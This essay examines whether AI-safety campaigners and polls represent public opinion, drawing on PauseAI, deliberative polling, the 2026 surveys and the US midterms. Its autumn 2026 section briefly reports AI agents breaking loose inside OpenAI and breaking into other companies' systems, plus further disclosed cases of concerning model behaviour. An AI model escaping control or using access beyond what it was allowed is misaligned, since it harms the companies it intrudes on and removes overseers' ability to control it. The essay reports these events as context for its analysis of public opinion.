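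The hardest test is whether supporters stay when the message changes. PauseAI's campaign "AI is not just coming for your job" uses worries about employment to start a conversation about catastrophe. If most of the people it attracts are still active a year later, when the emails are about treaties and extinction, they have taken up the cause; if they drift away, PauseAI had only the temporary support of people worried about their jobs. The group began counting participants only in 2026, so nobody can say yet whether they are staying.

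### Leicht's case against building a movement

Leicht thinks the attempt is a mistake however well the organisers behave. In September 2025, two weeks before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Leicht urged funders to dissociate themselves clearly from movement-building.

He argues that most people who want AI regulated aren't thinking about loss of control, so a movement that wants large numbers must appeal to fears about jobs, inequality or the environment, or to dislike of technology companies. PauseAI's experience supports him. A founding director of its Australian chapter estimates that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances.

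John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains existential risk to the public, accepts the premise and draws the opposite conclusion. He told Transformer that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". Da Rui and Fournes similarly expect the movement to grow as people realise that a pause would protect their own immediate interests. This is a sensible way to recruit people, but it makes it harder to claim to speak for them. The Australian chapter brings its conversations with politicians back to extinction, which is not the main concern of about half of its supporters. It could address this fairly easily by telling politicians that many of its supporters joined for other reasons.

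Leicht also objects that organised support makes unorganised support look staged. He says politicians care about 5,000 activists mainly as a sign of what millions of other voters feel, and that the activists stop being a reliable sign if a funded group has recruited and positioned them.

Suppose a senator thinks it equally likely that her voters are angry about AI or indifferent to it. A wave of phone calls has an 80% chance of happening if they are angry and a 20% chance if they are indifferent, so a wave should make her 80% sure that they are angry. Then she learns that a campaign group had a 50% chance of producing such a wave regardless of what voters felt. The chance of a wave is now 90% if they are angry and 60% if they are indifferent, so the same calls should make her only 60% sure, and the people who would have phoned anyway have less influence on her.

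Fournes reasonably answers that concentrated interests organise themselves, while diffuse ones need somebody to organise them. If organising disqualified people, politicians would have to ignore unions and churches, and would hear mostly from companies. PauseAI's volunteers are also hard to dismiss as paid participants. One software developer wrote that he had left his job and was volunteering full time. The senator's problem is that she doesn't know which calls the group produced. If callers say who asked them to phone, she can discount those calls and give the rest their full weight. Random-sample polls remain useful either way, because a campaign group can't choose whom the pollster contacts.

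His third objection is that stronger causes will capture the movement. He thinks safety advocates have to keep changing what they ask for, because the technology keeps changing. A movement built in 2023 to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4 would now be asking for something unworkable. A large AI safety movement can't change course like this without infighting, he argues, partly because it has no visible measure of success. Road safety campaigners can move from seat belts to speed limits and point to the number of deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction go down. Leicht expects members to turn to causes that offer clearer victories, such as fighting big corporations.

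PauseAI treats this danger seriously. It relies on a single simple demand, training, a code of conduct and the power to revoke the licence of a chapter that strays. Fournes argues that a movement built around one precise demand is harder to hijack. He also calls the pause an instrument, and da Rui and Fournes say they would back a better policy if one emerged. It would be difficult to combine these positions, because the more firmly members are committed to a pause, the harder it will be for the directors to replace it, as Leicht predicts.

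The defences also limit how well PauseAI can represent people. A chapter that drops its call for a pause because an outside faction has taken it over looks much like one whose members have honestly changed their minds. The directors can revoke the licence in either case, so they can block a change of aim even when it comes from the people PauseAI hopes to represent.

Other organisations can adopt PauseAI's demand without joining PauseAI. In August 2026, WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asked the European Union to lead efforts towards a temporary pause on dangerous AI systems. The petition also asked for stronger protection of personal data, legal liability for AI companies, and AI developed for human flourishing "rather than for investor profit". PauseAI could fairly be pleased that its idea has spread. But a politician could satisfy many of the signers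 by tightening data rules, and nobody would know how many had signed for the pause.

Leicht also worries that a movement's worst moments will damage moderate experts. In April 2026 police arrested a man accused of trying to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said that the man had never been a member and that none of his messages explicitly called for violence. Goldman also quotes a specialist in anti-technology extremism who warns against confusing violent groups with those that want regulation or a pause. Leicht thinks the public may confuse them anyway. That is a real drawback of having a movement, but it isn't evidence that PauseAI misrepresents anyone.

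Leicht would prefer narrow groups that can credibly speak for particular people, such as young people, workers or artists. This is an attractive account of representation, because a group of illustrators can find out what illustrators think, and its members can vote out its leaders. But he adds that such groups do less harm to safety organisations' reputations when outsiders can't identify them as "primarily safety-focused". If safety funders set them up for that reason, they would be a clearer example of staged support than PauseAI, which is open about what it wants.

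### The case for keeping quiet

By the spring of 2026, politicians such as Bernie Sanders had taken up the idea of a pause, and Leicht thought this made things worse. In *Seductive Salience*, he argues that once AI becomes a mass issue, its politics will depend on inflation, dislike of the president and the general mood of the country. He accepts that mass attention is good at blocking measures such as the moratorium on state AI laws. Writing a good law is harder, because people with different complaints have to agree on what it should do, and a slightly wrong rule on advanced AI might be worse than none. It could, for example, lead companies to keep their most powerful systems for internal use, where the public has even less control over them.

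He therefore wants to keep the issues that need precision out of public attention for a while. Officials would have at least until the 2028 presidential election approaches to work out a compromise, and voters would then judge the results. He also suggests that industry and its critics could use their political spending to steer politicians towards other subjects.

Alex McCoy of Humans First replied in Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the law. This is a strong answer because companies will surely be among those groups. Quiet negotiations still involve whoever can afford to take part. Leicht thinks safety groups now have enough money and access to hold their own. Even if he is right, that protects the safety groups' interests but not necessarily the truck driver's.

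Da Rui and Fournes would add that officials have no reason to use the time well if no voters are watching. The American government banned Fable, an AI model made by Anthropic, in June 2026 without any visible public campaign, which is evidence against their claim. Fournes conceded that policymakers sometimes act without a constituency, but argued that one executive can undo overnight what another did just as quickly. The ban lasted less than three weeks. Da Rui and Fournes also say that a movement has to exist before a crisis, because nobody can build one in the few days when politicians are suddenly willing to act.

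Leicht admits that his plan would delay the public's say and writes that this concern "keeps me up, too". He argues that voters elect representatives to work on hard problems and can judge them at the end of their term. Legislators often bargain in private, and few people object if the bill and the votes are public. A safety group also has no obligation to run a publicity campaign.

Spending money to steer candidates away from AI is different. Voters can punish a politician for a bad record on AI only if a rival brings it up, and under Leicht's plan lobbyists on both sides would discourage rivals from doing so. If politicians avoid AI, fewer people will also name it as a priority, and officials could then cite the low ranking as proof that voters don't mind.

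The delay is riskier still if the campaigners are right about how fast AI is advancing. A company could build a superintelligence in the meantime, and voters couldn't reverse that at the next election as they could a poor tax law. Leicht could answer that a badly written law passed in a panic might also do lasting damage, and he may be right about some of the bills proposed so far. His plan would be easier to accept if officials committed to a date for publishing what they had agreed and what they had rejected, and if nobody paid candidates to avoid the subject before then.

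## What people conclude after hearing the arguments

Campaigners can admit that few people have thought hard about superintelligence and still predict that most would agree with them after hearing the arguments. This is a claim about latent opinion in Key's sense. The direct way to test it is to give people the arguments and ask their opinion again.

The test is imperfect but much better than guessing. Voters reacting to a real disaster would hear accusations and slogans, and few would read a balanced briefing. The views people form in a calm discussion may therefore differ from the ones they would punish a senator for ignoring.

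### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens human survival. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience from before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 completed both surveys.

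The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%, or from 50% to 70% using midpoints. This overstates the change, because a median of ranges can only move in whole steps. The mean rose by about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

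People who had heard less about the subject moved further. (The table omits one person who had heard nothing.)

| How much they had heard before | People | Estimate went up | Estimate went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

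Before the talk, people who had heard a great deal about the risk gave much the same estimates as people who had heard a little. This casts doubt on an argument a campaigner might make, that most of the public resembles the first row and would become much more worried. If the arguments raised people's estimates permanently, the well-informed should have arrived more worried than the newcomers. The effect may fade, or shrink once people hear the counterarguments, or newcomers who give up an evening to this subject may be unusually worried already.

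Self-selection is the main reason this audience can't represent the public. Everyone there had chosen to attend an event about a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement, compared with 59% of American adults in Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll. Only about six of the 89 didn't agree, which is too few to show how sceptics respond. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because the talk annoyed them, the results leave out some of the people it failed to persuade. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, and add that people may have felt pressure to give higher estimates after a talk that argued for them.

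The survey also asked about danger and priority, but not about whether people wanted a ban, a pause or safety standards.

### Random selection and balanced briefings

Deliberative polling is meant to avoid both self-selected audiences and one-sided information. James Fishkin, a political scientist now at Stanford, devised it in 1988. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, pollsters question a random sample, then invite its members to spend a weekend discussing the subject. The participants receive balanced briefing materials, talk in small groups with trained moderators, and question experts and politicians who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the original questions again.

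Large majorities sometimes shrink after deliberation. In a British deliberative poll in 2010, the share of participants who wanted MPs and civil servants to disclose all their communications with lobbyists fell from 89% to 59%. In South Korea in 2011, support for continuing humanitarian aid to North Korea regardless of the nuclear issue rose from 43% to 78%. A campaigner who cites the 82% of voters who would hold off on smarter-than-human AI can't assume that the figure would stay that high after a weekend of deliberation.

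Opinions may also change because of the news. Better studies therefore put the same questions to a control group that doesn't deliberate, and estimate the effect of deliberation as

(*P*₂ − *P*₁) − (*C*₂ − *C*₁)

where *P* is support among participants, *C* is support in the control group, and 1 and 2 stand for before and after. Suppose support for a pause rises from 50% to 62% among participants, but also from 50% to 57% in the control group, because an AI system caused a blackout that week. Deliberation then accounts for only 5 points.

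A citizens' assembly also selects people at random, but it is usually smaller, and its members write recommendations instead of just answering a questionnaire. In an assembly of 40, the margin of error from chance alone is about 15 points, so if 60% of the members backed a pause, support in an equally well-informed public could plausibly be between 45% and 75%.

### What panels on AI have discussed

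Recent panels have mostly considered how people and companies should use AI rather than whether anyone should build more powerful systems. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a deliberative poll from October 2025 with 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, plus control groups of 273 and 67. The organisers took the agenda from Colorado's consumer AI law, which covers software that makes decisions about people in areas such as work, health care and housing, but does not cover generative AI. Participants would therefore have had little opportunity to discuss fears about superintelligence.

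The following month the same lab asked 503 people in the United States and India about AI agents, systems that plan and act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Meta, Microsoft and four other companies collaborated on the event. Academics and non-profit groups checked the briefing materials for balance. That is good protection against slanted facts but not against a narrow question, and the event was about how agents ought to behave, not whether to halt more capable ones.

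Participants in a Swiss assembly chose the issues themselves, which makes their assembly more informative. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) is the final report of the assembly, which met for four days in November 2025 at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected residents of French-speaking Switzerland. 734 of them answered a survey, and 177 of those volunteered for the assembly. The organisers then drew 40 volunteers by lot, adjusting each person's chances so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and politics.

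The 40 members made 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans and a task force against cybercrime. None of the proposals concerned extinction or a pause. The preamble comes closest, calling for limits on AI systems' capacity to make decisions autonomously. In the earlier survey, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than the 59% who were that concerned about job losses. Yet the assembly's five main issues included work but not uncontrollable AI.

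The members may have decided that other problems were more urgent, or that Switzerland could do little about this one. But they may also have heard hardly anything about it. The opening expert presentation covered AI's history, how it works, the resources it needs, open models and Swiss initiatives. Two members of parliament then discussed topics such as digital sovereignty and data security. People free to set their own agenda still choose mostly from what they know. The participants rated the organisers as highly neutral, but they could easily have missed an argument that was left out. One of their proposals was lasting public funding for AI research, with EPFL among the suggested recipients.

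By the end, the participants had come to view AI more favourably on average. Stanford CDDRL's publication list, *Science and Technology*, summarises Sveinung Arnesen, Fishkin and three colleagues' experiment, which had a similar result. The study had a control group, and participants became more supportive overall of specific uses of AI in decision-making after learning about them. But at Harvard, people heard about extinction and became more worried. So "informed" opinion depends a good deal on what the information is about, and an organiser can influence the outcome without saying anything false.

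Some panels have good reason to keep to a narrow subject. In the spring of 2026, 29 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County, in Washington State, spent about 40 hours considering how their county government should use AI. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the residents wanted a person to be responsible for any decision affecting someone's rights or benefits, and wanted independent checks on the AI systems. A county can apply such rules to its own offices, but it can't do much about superintelligence. The county council had also agreed beforehand to receive and respond to the proposals.

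A cheaper method is to put the briefing inside the questionnaire. *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, reports a 2025 survey that did this for several proposals, including a treaty on autonomous weapons. Experts from both sides had reviewed the arguments that the 1,202 respondents read. Afterwards, 79% wanted the government to test AI programs that make important decisions about people's lives before anyone could use them. Another proposal would require companies to disclose how they trained such programs. Most respondents were convinced by the argument that this was government over-reach and violated companies' privacy, but 74% still supported the rule, evidently because they decided the objection wasn't strong enough.

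This is encouraging for supporters of safety standards, though the programs approve loans and sort job applications, which is very different from escaping human control. The survey's respondents also didn't discuss anything with each other, and because the survey didn't record their views before the briefing, it can't show how many changed their minds.

None of these exercises tests whether an informed public would want to stop superintelligence. *Deliberative Polling*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, proposes using Fishkin's method to measure opinion on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people across most tasks. To test the campaigners' claim, the poll should let participants choose among a prohibition, a pause, mandatory standards and no new rules. A safety group confident in its case could pay for the poll and let an AI company choose half the experts.

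### Whether an informed sample speaks for anyone

Fishkin's lab says the changes of opinion in a deliberative poll "represent the conclusions the public would reach" if people had the chance to become better informed and more engaged. If this is right, a campaigner with a favourable result would have a good answer to critics who say poll respondents haven't thought about the question.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont objects particularly to assemblies with the power to make binding decisions, the kind that the British group Pull The Plug wants for AI. Members may start as a cross-section of the public, but learning changes them, as intended. By the end they know things that most people don't and may hold views that most people reject, so in her view they are no longer a representative sample. Everyone else would have to obey their decisions without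 having heard the reasons, which she calls blind deference. The rest of the public also hasn't authorised the members to decide.

Suppose 40 residents of a town spend four days considering whether to close a school. They begin 70% against closure and end 70% in favour, while the rest of the town is still 70% against. If the council closes the school and announces that the people have decided, many parents will object that they did not. The council would do better to publish the 40 residents' reasons and try to convince the parents, which is roughly how Lafont prefers such groups to be used.

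*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) offers three replies to her objection about the people left out. First, the sample comes from the whole public, so its conclusions show what the whole public would think under good conditions. Second, publicity can spread the participants' reasons to more people. Third, technology could let far more people deliberate, for instance through an online platform that runs discussions in groups of about ten, limits each turn to 45 seconds and encourages quiet members to speak.

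The first reply is that the result is a prediction, and it's a reasonable one if the sample and the briefing are good. The 962 people in the American climate deliberation analysed in the article shifted their views significantly on 66 of 72 propositions, so ordinary polls would have been a poor guide to what they thought after discussion. But even a correct prediction isn't authorisation. The third reply would answer Lafont's objection more fully if most people took part, which seems unlikely. In Switzerland, only about 1 in 40 of the people who received a letter volunteered.

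Lafont's argument that learning separates assembly members from the public is slightly too broad, since elected legislators also learn things their voters don't know. The important difference is that voters chose the legislators and can remove them. Assembly members do have an advantage over both legislators and campaigners, because they have no seat or organisation to protect and will soon return to ordinary life under whatever rules they recommend.

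AI campaigners could use a favourable deliberative poll to say that people who hear both sides tend to want a prohibition. But they couldn't say that the public wants one while ordinary polls showed that most people preferred standards. If they appeal to informed opinion, they would also have to accept unwelcome results, such as an assembly whose members become less worried about AI after learning about it for four days.

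### A say of their own

People may not want campaigners or a random sample to decide for them. In September 2026, a pollster surveyed 1,502 registered voters about AI for Who Decides, a new nonprofit. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reports for the news site Semafor that Democratic and Republican voters agreed that the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley, should decide the future of AI. Half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast, but AI came last among 13 issues they said they cared about.

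Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the state's law on advanced AI, launched Who Decides after losing a congressional primary. *Give the American people a say in how AI develops* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he has raised $10 million and hopes to raise another $20 million in 2027. He told Gioino that with AI "even the questions that are being asked are up for grabs". His own questions need a close look, because the alternative to the public deciding is Silicon Valley billionaires, who are very unpopular, and because "the public should decide" could mean a referendum, a vote in Congress, an assembly chosen by lot or simply more notice of the polls. Someone who wants to vote on superintelligence herself and someone who wants her senator to deal with it could both agree with that statement.

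The nonprofit's plans also rely on spokespeople. Bores wants to bring together AI advocacy organisations that Democrats already trust and agree on a minimum programme, though he says he will help them develop their own agendas rather than hand them one. This may be an effective way to pass a law, but the voters in his poll didn't ask for either advocacy organisations or billionaires to decide.

The Swiss survey is slightly better evidence of whom people would trust with the job. Asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI, 31% of respondents chose the Swiss government and 17% chose independent oversight bodies, such as NGOs and expert committees, while 27% didn't know. Only about a tenth of the people contacted answered, and governing AI is a bigger job than speaking about it. Even so, few respondents seem to have wanted unelected groups in charge. An American pollster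 could ask the question more directly by offering a national vote, Congress, a citizens' assembly and negotiation by campaign groups as separate options.

Such a poll might find that many people want something less demanding than a vote. *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?*, a survey release on Colorado, reports that 80% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans thought it very or extremely important for news outlets to say whether most Americans support a bill that Congress is about to vote on. The release comes from Voice of the People, a group that promotes public consultation. People can want legislators to know their opinion without wanting to spend two weekends in an assembly. AI came last of 13 issues in Bores's poll, so many people who want a say in it might not take part if doing so took much effort.

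## Autumn 2026: a rise in concern and an election

Latent opinion is hard to recognise until an event brings it out. In September 2026 the dangers of AI were suddenly in the news, and in November Americans elected a new Congress. These events are the best test so far of whether the worry that pollsters had recorded for years was latent in this sense. The test is imperfect, because no disaster had occurred and most voters had other things on their minds.

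### From a resignation to the streets

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the first anniversary of the book of that name, Yudkowsky, So8res (Nate Soares) and Sabien (2026) date the start of the trouble to May, when AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI. By July agents were breaking into other companies' systems. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of that month, and in August it emerged that the incidents had been worse than the company first implied.

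On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, publicly resigned. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure of the race to build advanced AI, though he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build it. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, wrote that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

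The heads of the major AI companies soon called for a slowdown and for federal legislation. On 15 September President Trump answered that there was "a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*, 2026). OpenAI then disclosed six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, which PBS News covered on 17 September in an interview with Coxon (*As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns*, 2026). On 18 September protesters marched outside OpenAI and Anthropic. In early October OpenAI dismissed three employees, one of whom believed the reason was putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

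Campaigners saw an opportunity. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, Fournes told people working in AI safety to set aside their other work for a few days and contact journalists and policymakers. He believed that the events since Coxon's resignation had opened the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can safely support, about as far as it would ever go, and he warned that it would soon close. His warning fits poorly with the idea that a hidden majority had just begun to speak up, since people who start speaking up don't usually stop within a week. But Fournes may have been thinking of politicians and editors, whose attention does move on that fast.

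### What the September polls measured

The most alarming figure came from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, in which 73% of adults were concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Of all adults, 38% were very concerned and 35% were somewhat concerned. The word "potentially" makes it easy to be somewhat concerned, so the 38% is a safer measure of how many people were alarmed.

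Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans came first, by 52% to 33%. People who chose humans may also fear autonomous agents, so the result doesn't show that only a minority shares the activists' main fear. Activists also count human misuse, such as using AI to make a bioweapon, among the catastrophes they warn about. The result matters more for the choice of remedy. Controls on who can use a powerful model might satisfy someone who fears criminals, but they would do little about a model that acts on its own.

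None of this shows whether concern had risen, which requires asking the same question at two different times, as Quinnipiac did. In September, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought the opposite. The pollster describes this as little changed since March, even though in the meantime AI agents had broken into companies, a researcher had resigned in alarm and the president had denounced a conspiracy. Opinion had already soured by 30 March, when Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a growing number of Americans saw more harm than good.

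By contrast, YouGov found that concern about AI was rising quickly when it polled for *The Economist* between 18 and 21 September. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) also reports a wide party gap, with 53% of Democrats calling the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

Both pollsters may be right. Quinnipiac's repeated question was about people's own daily lives, and a truck driver's daily life was the same in September as in March. YouGov asked about the risks of AI, which could bring to mind that week's news. Similarly, in 2023 most Americans agreed with the extinction statement, but worry about AI in daily life was no higher afterwards. If this explanation is correct, the autumn's events changed people's views of the world more than their expectations for their own lives, and those expectations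 are mostly what people vote on.

Questions about the pace of AI don't show a clear rise in concern either. The table compares three national polls that offered similar answer choices. The January figures are from a Fox News poll in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the mid-year figures are from YouGov's *Trump's approval falls to Biden levels, AI concern remains high*.

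| Poll in 2026 | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January | 59% | 33% | 6% |
| Economist/YouGov, by June | 71% | 27% | 2% |
| AP-NORC, late September | 64% | 27% | 8% |

Three pollsters with different samples and slightly different wording can easily produce differences as large as the rise and fall in concern in the first column. A campaigner could claim a surge by quoting only the first two rows, or an industry lobbyist a decline by quoting only the last two. The rows do support the more modest claim that, well before September, most Americans thought AI was moving too fast.

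Headlines made some results sound stronger than they were. In a Politico poll published on 16 September, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity". Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented this judgement about risk as fear, though a person can think a risk is moderate without fearing it. In the same article, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, wanted to "pump the brakes" until there were rules that included mandatory safeguards and a testing regime. Those rules are close to what most voters had chosen in June. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise summed up its September poll as showing that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

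### The charge that the panic was manufactured

In the conservative press, Eastman (2026) made a more detailed claim of conspiracy than Trump had. The article, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, mocked the marchers of 18 September as a "small but vocal contingent" with apocalyptic predictions. The protests do seem to have been small. Fortune illustrated its story on the AP-NORC poll with a photograph of a small group holding signs outside New York's City Hall.

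The autumn's campaigning could at most have added to a majority that already existed. By June, before the resignation and the marches, 71% of Americans had told YouGov that AI was moving too fast. The marches were also small, and if a few dozen people could frighten most of the country within a fortnight, campaigners would have done it years ago.

A better version of the charge is that campaigners had been trying to shift public opinion since 2023 and journalists had passed on their message. There is some evidence that they intended this. Fournes has written that getting more people to "freak out as fast as possible" is the best way to lower the odds of extinction, and in September he urged supporters to offer briefings to reporters who felt out of their depth. A campaign that works through the news is hard to detect in a poll, because a respondent frightened by a television report won't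 know who briefed the producer.

Alarm also came from the AI companies themselves. Coxon and Hubinger were industry researchers, and executives, not just activists, asked for a slowdown. According to a poll that Hashim and colleagues cite, 60% of the electorate thought AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers. Quinnipiac found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results are compatible because people often believe someone they distrust when he says something against his own interest, as when a tobacco executive says that cigarettes kill. A skeptic could reply that warning about an all-powerful product also advertises it.

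A poll before September and another afterwards would measure only the total change in concern. They couldn't show how much of any rise was due to events, news coverage or campaigning, because all three were at work in the same weeks. Events and coverage are especially hard to separate, since almost everyone outside the companies knew about break-ins by AI agents only from the news.

The effect of campaigning is easier to measure if the campaigning was heavier in some places than in others. The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign began in five states. If its advertisements were still concentrated there in September, a pollster could have used the rest of the country as a control group, as in a deliberative poll, and subtracted the change in concern elsewhere from the change in the five states. National news reaches every state, so its effect should cancel out. For example, if concern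 had risen from 60% to 72% in the five states and from 60% to 69% elsewhere, the advertisements would account for about 3 points.

Ordinary polls are too small to detect an effect like that. With 1,000 people in each of the four surveys (one before and one after in each group of states), the margin of error on the final figure is about 6 points, so a 3-point result could easily be chance. A 3-point margin would take almost 4,000 people in each survey. The institute also presumably chose its states for a reason, and voters there may have been reacting differently to the news anyway. So neither the critics nor the campaigners can use the September polls to show where the concern came from.

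Whether the concern was manufactured matters less than both sides suppose. Disch's argument about mobilisation applies here, since an opinion isn't false just because somebody worked to produce it. If a neighbour runs down the street shouting that there is a gas leak, he causes all of the residents' alarm, but whether they should thank him depends on whether there is a leak. The agents did break into companies, so people who became more worried when they learned this were reacting to a fact. Critics can fairly call concern "manufactured" if people were told something untrue, but they would need to say what that was.

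### What voters ranked in October

In October, AI's place among voters' concerns depended almost entirely on how pollsters asked. Gallup interviewed registered voters between 1 and 19 October about 11 issues. Saad's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (2026) reports that the economy, health care and the war with Iran came top. Half called the economy and health care extremely important, according to 每经网's *最新民调：美国选民对中期选举关注度创历史新高* (2026), a Chinese report on the same poll. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) adds that 30% said the same of data-centre construction. A month earlier, technology still stood at 1% in Gallup's running record of what people consider the country's most important problem.

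In a separate October survey of 1,119 adults, AP-NORC asked which issues were among the most important to their vote, and 35% included AI. The *New York Times* and Siena asked voters to name their single most important issue in their own words. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *Was this the AI election?*

| October poll | What people could do | AI or data centres | A leading issue |
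|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Name several issues as important to their vote | 35% (AI) | 85% (the economy) |
| Gallup | Rate each issue separately | 30% "extremely important" (data centres) | 50% (the economy) |
| *New York Times*/Siena | Name one issue in their own words | Under 0.5% (either) | not compared here |

The 35% is less impressive next to the other answers. The shares for the economy, the cost of living, health care, Iran and AI add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of those five issues. AI was on many people's lists but rarely at the top. Gallup's 30% also needs care, because it measures how strongly people feel on both sides. People who want a data centre for the jobs may also find the subject extremely important.

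If opinion on AI were latent in Key's sense, AI should have risen on voters' list of priorities that autumn, but in answers to the open question it apparently didn't. Dahl's account, in which a large majority has a mild preference, fits this result better than it fit the earlier polls. A defender of Key could object that the autumn brought only warnings, and that voters might behave quite differently after an AI system had killed people. The autumn provides no evidence about that.

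But Key's idea was mainly about politicians, and their behaviour did change. In the spring, only 6% of senior congressional staff had put AI among the three issues that would matter most to voters. By 9 October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) were describing many Democratic proposals in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, and the Republican chairman of a House committee supported a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. A month after the president's remarks about a conspiracy, the White House had a Super Intelligence Force, which at its first meeting commissioned a report on risks that included control of the models. Perhaps these politicians, like Key's nervous congressman, imagined the advertisement an opponent would run after a disaster. But they had also just heard the heads of the AI companies ask for legislation, which might have moved them to act whatever voters thought.

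### What the election authorised

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. Hashim (2026) wrote the next morning, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, that AI didn't seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. But The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributed the victories at least partly to Democrats' success in exploiting anxiety about AI and technology. Two days later, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) suggested in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that AI touched on things that did decide votes, such as the economy and a sense that the government serves the wealthy.

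Hashim's judgement seems the soundest. High prices and an unpopular war are enough to explain a landslide against the president's party without AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 67% of adults in a September AP-NORC poll disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. But a later AP-NORC poll found that 64% disapproved of his performance overall, so most of those who disapproved of his handling of AI would probably have disapproved of his handling of any issue.

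Local ballot measures are much better evidence, because voters decided on a policy rather than a person. More than 30 measures restricting data centres passed. Residents had an opinion strong enough to act on when they got the chance, which is how latent opinion is supposed to work. But they authorised only limits on data centres, and none of the measures concerned superintelligence.

Candidates who won after promising to regulate AI gained the authority to try, because voters chose them and can remove them at the next election. Campaigners gained no such authority, even if every candidate they liked won, because they weren't on the ballot and voters can't remove them.

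It is also hard to tell from a candidate's win whether voters support a particular policy of hers. Suppose 100 people vote, and 55 of them elect a candidate who promises cheaper medicine and strict AI rules. All 55 want the medicine, but only 30 want the AI rules. Among the 45 who voted for her opponent, 15 also want the AI rules. She wins comfortably, though only 45 of the 100 voters support her AI policy. In 2026 the polls suggest the reverse, that many people who voted Republican also wanted AI regulated. Either way, an election decides who makes policy, but polls are a better guide to what people think about a single subject.

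The winners hadn't all promised the same thing. Irwin and colleagues expect Democrats to fracture over AI, because many different types of Democrat won and they had little consensus. Data centres had played a prominent part in major races, as Ortutay and Sanders noted in October, but candidates who criticised them aren't necessarily allies of campaigners against extinction. A congresswoman who promised lower electricity bills has a mandate to deliver them, but she hasn't promised a treaty on superintelligence, and her election doesn't show that her voters want one.

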